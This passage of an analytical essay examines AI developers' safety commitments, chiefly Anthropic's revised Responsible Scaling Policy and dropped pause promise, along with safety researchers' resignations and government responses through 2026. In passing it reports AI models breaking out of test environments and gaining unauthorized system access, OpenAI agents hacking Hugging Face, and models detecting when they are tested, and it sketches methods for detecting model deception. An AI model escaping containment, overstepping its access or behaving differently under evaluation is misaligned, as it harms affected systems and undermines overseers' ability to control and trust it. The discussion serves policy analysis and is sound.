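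Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models were about to outgrow its safety measures. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and it would set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the power it expected to be dangerous. A model just below the threshold in one test would be at about two thirds of the dangerous level by the next, so the company should catch it in time. If a model turned out to have passed the dangerous level already, Anthropic would lock it away and consider deleting it. The company would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

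In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and only if AI would help in the defense.

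Anthropic then changed the policy several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July 2026 version, ends with a list of the revisions.

| Date | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three; signs that a model can copy itself lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | Frequent tests were rushed; such abilities didn't need level 3 safeguards |
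| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and the main threat was misuse by many users |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | One company can't keep the overall risk low |
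| April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff | Some information is too sensitive |

Some of these changes were reasonable, and others added oversight. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to demand outside reviews. Anthropic also takes its rules seriously enough to report small lapses in the first year, including one set of tests that finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

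The timing in 2025 is less reassuring. Anthropic first applied level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It had promised to define level 4 tests by then, but dropped that promise less than two months earlier. It also narrowed the level 3 security requirement in May. Both changes could be signs that promises weaken as they start to constrain the company, though perhaps people only discover what is wrong with a rule when they have to follow it.

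Still, Anthropic did apply the safeguards, because it couldn't show that its new model was safe without them. It developed filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons, and kept them even though they cost money and annoyed some customers.

### The rewrite of February 2026

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both describe a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the early versions the same way. Anthropic removed this commitment to pause on February 24, 2026.

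Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping its promise to pause. First, it said its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, the American government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services, which would probably take a government's help. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Co-founder Jared Kaplan gave Time much the same explanation, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

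Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote more frankly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He didn't think pausing alone would be good for the world, because some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity.

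Karnofsky's best argument is that requiring a company to stop if it declares a model dangerous makes honesty harder, because everyone involved has an enormous incentive to find that the model isn't dangerous. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but he had felt that pressure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. A rule isn't very safe if it depends on a judgment that subjective, made by people who stand to lose from one of the answers.

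But this is also an argument for letting someone else make the judgment, which Anthropic could have done while keeping the promise. Instead it dropped the promise and continued to make the decision itself. It also moved toward outside review, but the reviewers can only criticize its reasoning, not stop a model.

Karnofsky also said that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This seems too generous to the 2023 version, which had a footnote stating nearly the opposite and a much narrower emergency exception. The October 2024 version did include a footnote stating that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a firm promise.

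A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

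The new policy replaces the promise with published goals and regular reports on risk. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them, and Karnofsky thinks embarrassment is a good motivator when a goal is achievable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers a little evidence for this. It reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapon filters almost three months early, in October. But Anthropic could do that work without slowing down, and the old promise mattered because it covered the case where the company would have to slow down.

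### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2026 policy still contains some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
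| Every competitor at or near that level has a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The first row is a written version of the plan that Alexander reconstructed in 2023, in which the company uses its lead to work on safety for as long as the lead lasts. The plan is more believable as a written policy than as a guess about a company's thinking. But it requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, which Anthropic may never have if leads last only a few months. The last row describes the race as it has mostly looked since 2022.

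Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind warns in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them too.

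In 2023, before any of these clauses were written, Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies like Anthropic's. METR suggested that a company might keep developing AI if it had tried everything else and its rivals' recklessness would make the risk unacceptable whether or not the company stopped. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's current rules are less strict. If it justifies going ahead by pointing to rivals, it must publish that reasoning and describe what it has done to get governments to act, and its board and the Trust must approve.

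Conditional promises make sense in a stag hunt, where each company will be careful as long as the others are. But if three companies each promise to be as careful as the others and one relaxes its rules, the second and then the third may relax theirs without breaking a promise. A single company that never made the promise can also start this process.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't expect any frontier company to slow development significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. The pause doesn't contradict him, since a company can stop releasing models and still train them and use them internally. But it is the kind of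 conduct to expect if the last premise is true, and it probably cost Anthropic money, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. How much weight the pause deserves as evidence depends on whether Anthropic maintains it when a rival releases a better model.

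## Who became more pessimistic because of developers' conduct

A company's conduct can make a catastrophe seem more likely. Speeding up AI leaves alignment researchers less time, and breaking one promise makes the company's other promises less believable. A company that depends on investors and partners who want products may find it harder to stop when a system looks dangerous. Managers who cut corners on a chatbot may also do so on a more dangerous system.

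Many of the people who spoke out after ChatGPT mentioned more than one of these reasons. Some said the risk had gone up, some said they no longer trusted a company, which might or might not have changed their estimate of the risk, and others were alarmed by conduct they had already expected. Few of them gave numbers, and nobody quoted here gave all three of an earlier estimate, a later estimate, and a breakdown of how much companies' behavior had contributed to the change.

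### Less time for alignment research

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who already believed that AGI would kill everyone by default, came closest to reporting a higher estimate. In *AI #1* (2023), a roundup of the week in February when Bing's chatbot was threatening people, he wrote that ChatGPT and Bing had pulled enormous resources into AI and created an intense race. He thought this made AGI likely to arrive sooner and more likely to go badly.

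Mowshowitz gave no number, though, and he saw a possible benefit. Bing had frightened people at a time when it could do little damage, so it might serve as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. But it might also backfire if companies added precautions that only suppressed later warnings, or learned that an outrageous launch attracts attention. He didn't say which effect he expected to be larger.

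He was alarmed partly because the release surprised him. He wrote that people had worried for years about AI companies racing each other, but he wouldn't normally have expected Microsoft to release a chatbot in this state only two and a half months after ChatGPT. He thought the likeliest explanation came from the writer Gwern, who was speculating from outside the company. Gwern guessed that the chatbot had been an ordinary project until ChatGPT became a hit, and that Microsoft had then rushed it out to beat Google.

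Scott Alexander's March 2023 comparison of OpenAI with an oil company, in Astral Codex Ten, was also partly about lost time. He imagined environmentalists who would have solar power ready by 2045, and an oil company whose new fuel would put every major city underwater by 2031. The environmentalists would be angry about the lost years, no matter how nice a statement the company then published.

When a forecast gets shorter, the companies' conduct explains only part of the change. Suppose someone used to expect superintelligence in 2043 and now expects it in 2031. If ten of those twelve years come from discovering that language models work better than expected, OpenAI's hurry accounts for only the other two. (The split is invented.) Alexander didn't try to divide the change this way, and it would be hard to do because the launches that revealed how far AI had come also attracted the money that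 sped it up.

### Less trust in what companies say

Alexander had come to trust OpenAI less, partly because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed in November 2022 after committing fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had published many well-written statements about doing good, and Alexander had found many people at FTX likable, just as he liked people at OpenAI. Afterwards he wished he had been more suspicious of charming founders who claim to be saving the world while running aggressive businesses. Such founders may be lying, or their plans may fail before doing any good.

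He gave no estimate of his own, and he wrote that he hated this conclusion and was trying to resist it. He ended hopefully, guessing that the embarrassment over Bing had made OpenAI more open to outside safety tests. He also set himself a reminder to check a year later whether the company had clarified its promise to stop competing.

The collapse of FTX is a good reason to discount companies' professed ideals in general, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI in particular. It should therefore have lowered his trust in every company with a noble mission, including any that deserved that trust.

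Stronger evidence came from inside OpenAI in 2024. The year before, the company had set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and had pledged it 20% of its computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, according to The Next Web. Leike, who had also been OpenAI's head of alignment, complained that over several years the company's safety culture had given way to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

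Leike was describing the company's priorities, not the probability of a catastrophe. He was well placed to judge those priorities because he had been responsible for the work that he said was losing out. OpenAI later lost or disbanded two more teams concerned with the dangers of AGI, one in October 2024 and one in February 2026. Those changes are weaker evidence, because people can continue safety work in other departments. The team that was supposed to receive a fifth of the company's computing power lasted less than a year, which is stronger evidence.

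Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI after writing his 2021 story about the coming years, also left in 2024. That August he told Fortune (2024) that he believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for everything that would come with it. He described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was considered fit to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

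Kokotajlo's account damages trust in OpenAI because outsiders learn about dangers inside a company mostly from what its researchers publish. If lobbyists help decide what OpenAI's researchers publish, a lack of published warnings is no longer very reassuring.

### Less freedom to stop

Toby Ord returned to the estimates in *The Precipice* in a talk on February 4, 2024, titled *The Precipice Revisited*. He argued that the AI race, which had mainly involved OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, changed in 2023 when the largest companies on Earth joined it. He thought these companies didn't understand the dangers as well as those laboratories did.

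The laboratories couldn't ignore these companies, which supplied the huge amounts of computing power that language models need. In return, the companies wanted to get products quickly and have more say over the research. Ord feared that they would push the laboratories into riskier releases and resist helpful regulation. He also thought a laboratory would find it much harder to "pull the emergency brake" if its systems started to look too dangerous.

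Ord's worry applies even to a laboratory run by sensible people. Its leaders might recognize the danger and want to stop, but no longer have full control over the decision.

Still, Ord didn't report a higher estimate. He called the racing "bad" but AI risk as a whole "mixed", because the shift to language models had advantages and governments had begun to respond. He said none of the probabilities in his book had moved very far, including the one in ten for AI. But these figures are usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten, so an estimate can rise from 8% to 15% and still be given as "about one in ten".

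By 2026, people inside the companies were describing the same trap. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on September 8, after three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that both companies had admitted earlier that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

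Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt locked in a race. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes his explanation: "They believe no one else will act responsibly."

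His description of Anthropic is more discouraging than that of OpenAI, because better evidence might change minds at OpenAI, while people at Anthropic apparently already have that evidence.

But Coxon was mostly making a prediction. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He also suspected that the company's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and made pushing ahead easier to justify. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake.

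Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, said companies kept building more powerful models partly for commercial reasons and partly because they feared that less careful rivals would build them first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

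Hubinger's number doesn't measure how much the race had worried him. He didn't say what his estimate used to be. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, and the reason he gave for his estimate was that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. That reason is at least as much a judgment about the technical problem as about the company.

About a week before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. His example was an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, but he thought this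 was partly luck, which would make a company's record of accidents a poor guide to how careful it is.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticized AI companies before the United Nations Security Council on September 23. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said the companies offer no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they admit their products pose, yet say they are locked in a race to make those products more powerful.

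A company that doesn't want to stop has an incentive to say that it can't. Anthropic decided in November to pause general releases, which suggests that it had more freedom than Coxon's description implies, at least over what it sells.

### How people behave under pressure

In TIME on March 29, 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted Satya Nadella's boast about making Google dance with the launch of Bing and wrote, "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane world." He took the remark as a sign of how far people were from taking AI risk seriously enough. He also criticized OpenAI's plan to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and said DeepMind had no plan at all.

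In the article, Yudkowsky expected everyone to die if somebody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, but he gave no probability. He had been about as pessimistic the year before. He used Nadella's boast as an illustration and didn't say that it had changed his mind.

Yudkowsky was surprised and encouraged when friends told him that people outside the AI industry, when they first hear that AGI might cause extinction, tend to say that maybe we shouldn't build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to the industry. If his friends' experience is typical, the problem is less human nature than the position AI developers are in.

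Holden Karnofsky reacted more mildly in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (February 2023). He said the chatbot didn't pose even a remote risk of global catastrophe, and he thought its rudeness might be easy to fix. But he was disturbed that no outsider could explain its behavior with any confidence. He wrote that companies were racing to build ever larger "digital brains" with very little idea of what was going on inside them.

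He warned that if attitudes and market dynamics didn't change, companies might one day rush out systems able to defeat all of humanity in the same competition for customers. He was alarmed about where things were heading but put no number on the risk. Three years later, when he led the rewrite that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, the market dynamics he had warned about were shaping his own advice.

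David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026 that he had resigned after three and a half years at the company. He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news article. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported. He wanted the kind of rigor that people expect at a nuclear power plant.

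Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as objecting that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

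Bing's mistakes did little harm beyond insulting a few users. But if each new system can do more damage than the last, the same conduct becomes more dangerous every year, even if the company stays just as careful. This is a serious challenge to the argument that companies learn best from small mistakes.

Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio (2026) drew on his own behavior in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, and said he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

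Bengio's advice to leave contradicts the case for safety-focused companies, which is that careful people do more good at the frontier than outside it. His confession that he talked himself out of worrying for years helps explain why he might doubt this. He was a professor with no product to launch, and an employee with a deadline and shares in the company may find it even easier. But if everyone who worries about safety follows his advice, those who worry least will be left to make the decisions.

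### Conduct or shorter timelines?

Loss of trust and general alarm were much more common than a higher estimate.

| Person | Date | Main reason for concern | What the person reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | February 2023 | Less time; behavior under pressure | More risk from the race, with a possible benefit |
| Karnofsky | February 2023 | Behavior under pressure | Alarm |
| Alexander | March 2023 | Less time; a company's word | Less trust, with some hope |
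| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | Behavior under pressure | Alarm that fitted his existing view |
| Ord | February 2024 | Ability to stop | Racing bad, overall risk mixed |
| Leike | May 2024 | Behavior under pressure | Less trust in OpenAI |
| Kokotajlo | August 2024 | A company's word | Less trust in OpenAI |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Ability to stop | Less trust in OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Benton | September 2026 | Behavior under pressure | Alarm about the whole industry |
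| Robinson | October 2026 | Behavior under pressure | Less trust in OpenAI |
| Bengio | September and October 2026 | Ability to stop; behavior under pressure | Alarm, and less trust in the companies |

Even when someone clearly became more worried, it is hard to tell how much of the worry came from companies' conduct and how much from faster progress. Coxon told Axios that he reached his breaking point because models were improving quickly and becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to win. He said it was now a "daily fact" of the job that models can detect when someone is testing them. Kokotajlo's view that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI would have been much less urgent if he had thought AGI was thirty years away. In Robinson's argument, conduct and progress can't be separated, because the danger comes from applying the same habits to stronger systems.

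Bengio's letter is similarly ambiguous. He used to tell himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find solutions in time. ChatGPT ended his complacency, but he could have stopped believing the risks were remote because of what the technology could do, and stopped counting on others to find solutions because of how people were responding to it.

He is also an unusually clear example of someone who became more optimistic about the technical problem while still thinking badly of the companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic because he thought he saw a way to build safe AI around a model that has no goals and only makes honest predictions. But he had also complained that companies were putting their money into AI agents, which act on their own, because "that's where they can make the fast buck."

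People's discussions of their AI risk estimates on online forums in 2023 suggest that many things were changing at once. One person, whose timelines hadn't changed, had lowered their estimate from about 30% to about 25% because governments had taken GPT-4 more seriously than expected.

Another person had also become moderately less worried, thanks to a more open public debate, but said that shorter timelines had canceled out some of the improvement. This person was less worried overall despite having lost confidence in Sam Altman's leadership of OpenAI and being more worried about Facebook's support for freely available models.

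A third person expected AGI sooner but thought a disaster was less likely, because language models might learn what people mean by "good" before they can deceive anyone. A fourth had become more pessimistic after seeing how cheap and widely available advanced AI would be, and how easily people could give it a destructive goal. Another hadn't really changed their mind since GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

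Hardly anyone in these discussions named developers' conduct as the main reason their views changed. One participant warned against raising an estimate every time people behave irrationally, because that can mean counting the same evidence twice. For example, someone who became more pessimistic about corporate recklessness because of Bing shouldn't adjust by the full amount again after each later reckless launch.

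To isolate the effect of conduct, people would have to say what they would have thought if AI had advanced just as fast but the companies had behaved better. Ord came closest, listing the race separately from the technology and governments' response, but he didn't say how much each affected his view.

### The people who speak in public

Public statements aren't a representative sample of what people in the field think. An employee who is satisfied with the company's safety work has little reason to write about it, and such a post would probably get fewer views than Coxon's, which got more than 150 million. Resignations over safety are also rare. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement of this kind since 2023.

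The bias can also run the other way, if public statements make people inside AI companies look calmer than they are. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that researchers were more willing to say such things privately than publicly.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people still employed at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But like the people who quit, the signers were self-selected. Signing also doesn't show that they had raised their estimates of the risk, since someone who had always put it at 5% could sign just because they wanted a way to slow down.

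Money also affects who speaks out. After Robinson's essay was published, one commenter proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The suspicion is that people start to object on moral grounds once they no longer need to work. Coxon fits this less well than most, because he left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still had some in OpenAI. Even where the suspicion is correct, the warning can still be true, and rich employees may be the ones who can afford to give it.

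The outside critics of early 2023 have a different problem, which is that they were reading each other. Karnofsky didn't have access to Bing's chatbot and relied on posts and articles about it. He recommended Mowshowitz's collection of examples, and both relied on Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Because they became alarmed in the same month after reading the same screenshots and the same explanation, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had investigated independently.

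## Responses that pointed the other way

A government can limit the harm a careless company does, and the company may become more careful once its own models frighten its staff. Some people concluded from how governments, the public and eventually developers responded to ChatGPT that pessimists had overstated their case. Several had reached this view by early 2024, when most of the evidence was only months old.

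### The political reaction to ChatGPT

In his February 2024 talk, Ord called the AI race bad but the change in governance good. His account of the change begins in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China. He took this as a sign that the United States was serious about controlling access to the computing power behind advanced AI. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 were then released within four months of one another, and concern about AI grew quickly.

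In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio urged governments to act on existential risks from AI. Later that month they and many other prominent people signed a short statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, soon issued a similar statement. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of frontier models, and Britain hosted a summit at which 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and Britain also founded AI safety institutes.

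Ord was amazed that it took only 16 months for extinction from AI to go from an academic worry to a respectable position in world politics. But most of what he listed was talk, and the main exception for AI companies was Biden's order. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

### Barnett on an "inattentive humanity"

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, drew a stronger conclusion in November 2023. He argued that many stories about AI catastrophe assume, usually without saying so, that society will notice the danger too late or do very little about it. He called this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and thought events had shown it was false.

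One of his examples was a story that Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had published in 2022. In the story, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another AI tries to escape from its data center, and the public forgets each incident as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, a commenter, had found the public's reaction implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to a series of worse ones, but would be much more afraid of a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

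Barnett thought 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. Governments had reacted to AI while it was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy, so they would probably react more strongly to something worse. He also thought the timing showed that language models had prompted the reaction more than any campaign by people who were already worried. If so, the reaction didn't depend on a few campaigners keeping politicians' attention.

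Barnett could see why earlier writers had expected no reaction. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a small team with a "brain in a box in a basement" that would become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours. Governments would not have regulated such a system because they would not have known about it. But companies were now selling each generation of AI to the public, and Barnett expected regulation to become stricter and broader as the systems improved.

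Barnett also made a forecast about a hard case. He had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still didn't expect to see. Habryka mentioned any system of tests that would hold up against an AI that was trying to deceive its testers. Barnett put the chance at 60% to 90% that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Testers might, for instance:

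- put the model in a realistic simulation and watch what it does
- alter its internal settings so that it is in effect drunk, and then question it
- have a separate model act as a lie detector

He didn't claim that such tests would catch every deception. If deception proved very hard to detect, he expected the evidence to accumulate and regulators to adapt.

The forecast is about whether sensible rules will exist, so someone could accept even the 90% figure and still expect a disaster if a sufficiently clever system can defeat the tests. Barnett knew that governments could get the details wrong, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about having none. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from getting around copy protection even when they weren't infringing copyright. Some critics blame the law for discouraging research on cryptography.

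### How much the pessimists got wrong

A participant in another online discussion argued more bluntly that "doomers", meaning people with high catastrophe estimates, had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT. The participant said that he or she and others had predicted this at the time, and wanted doomers to draw a more general lesson. If they had trusted their own detailed theories too much when thinking about politics, they might have made the same mistake about how suddenly AI would become powerful and how likely it was to kill everyone.

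Someone who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 conceded part of this in a reply. The writer acknowledged that some developments had alarmed a good number of people, contrary to what appears to have been Yudkowsky's claim about fire alarms, and resolved to rely less on Yudkowsky's rhetoric where no clearly stated model supported it. But the writer thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been warranted, because governments might still do something catastrophically counterproductive.

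The reply also described an objection that the events of 2023 don't resolve. The writer had not known of any policy that would help, so had seen little point in allies gaining political power without a plan for using it. A government can be very alarmed about AI and still not know what to require of a company whose model might be deceiving its testers.

Politicians' reactions to a chatbot provide little evidence about whether engineers can align a superintelligence. But they do weaken high estimates of AI risk that relied on nobody paying attention.

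### What became of the 2023 policies

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it, including its reporting requirement, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Barnett had called the order a clear sign that society would take AI risk seriously, but the next president could revoke it on his own.

Laws have lasted better than some other responses. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025 the act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California passed a law on frontier models in 2025, and New York followed.

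California's law comes close to the subject of Barnett's forecast. It requires companies to report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe substantially more likely, but it doesn't require them to look for deception with the kinds of tests Barnett described. The period his forecast covers has more than eight years left.

Trump's position shifted during 2026. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That month the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Amodei also credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with encouraging companies to accept outside evaluators on their premises. In early November Trump told reporters he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters. By November 19 he was telling foreign leaders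 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Leaders elsewhere were more willing to commit themselves, at least in public statements. On September 21, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had not signed, but it hosted its own declaration seven weeks later.

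So Barnett seems to have been right about attention. He has been only partly right about rules, because Europe and some American states tightened theirs while the federal government dropped its most important requirement as models became more capable. A warning in Ord's talk fits this record better than his optimism about governance. During the Covid pandemic, he said, people united against the threat for a few months and then split along the usual political lines. Even after all those deaths, Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little preparing for the next pandemic.

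Barnett's argument also depended on AI improving gradually enough for regulators to keep up. Amodei is less confident of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI went from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature might pass only one major law on AI in that time, even if engineers might call the progress gradual.

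### What developers declared in 2026

In 2026 developers themselves began asking for limits and sometimes held back their own models. None of these steps was legally binding, so the best available way to judge how serious the companies were is to look at what they gave up.

| When | What happened | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI says a security incident made it pause training | Lost training time |
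| July 28 | Employees publish a letter about slowing AI down | Almost none |
| September 12 | Four leading developers endorse a slower pace | None until they slow down |
| Late September | News breaks that OpenAI has canceled GPT-6.1 Astra | A delayed flagship model |
| November 9 | Ten companies sign the Paris Call | Small |
| November 30 | Anthropic reveals a training delay and pauses general releases | Lost time and probably sales |

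The July letter from AI company employees had more than 1,200 signatures by the day after its publication, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers wanted the tools to slow down AI development if that became necessary, but weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported the letter, saying in a statement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

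Signers risked very little, especially when senior executives had signed too. But the request itself was useful. Before ChatGPT, Paul Christiano had doubted that developers could keep an agreement, mainly because they couldn't check on each other without giving away their research. Tools that solved this problem would make a slowdown possible among companies that want one but don't trust their rivals.

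In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The four biggest AI developers all endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access an employee has.
2. Democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of AI development.
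3. The United States works with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the evaluators have since started work. Insiders with good access can notice if the company skips a test, so the commitment was more than a declaration. The other two steps depend on governments.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares and advertising a $30 trillion market. The leading company may also benefit from a general slowdown, because its rivals would have more trouble catching up. An endorsement from a company that is behind is therefore somewhat better evidence than one from the leader, though this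 doesn't make the proposal insincere or wrong.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers reacted to the September call in different ways. By late October, Washington was losing patience with AI executives, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described them as a growing political liability. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes the vice president in its headline, which adds that nobody seems willing to slow the race.

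### The Paris Call

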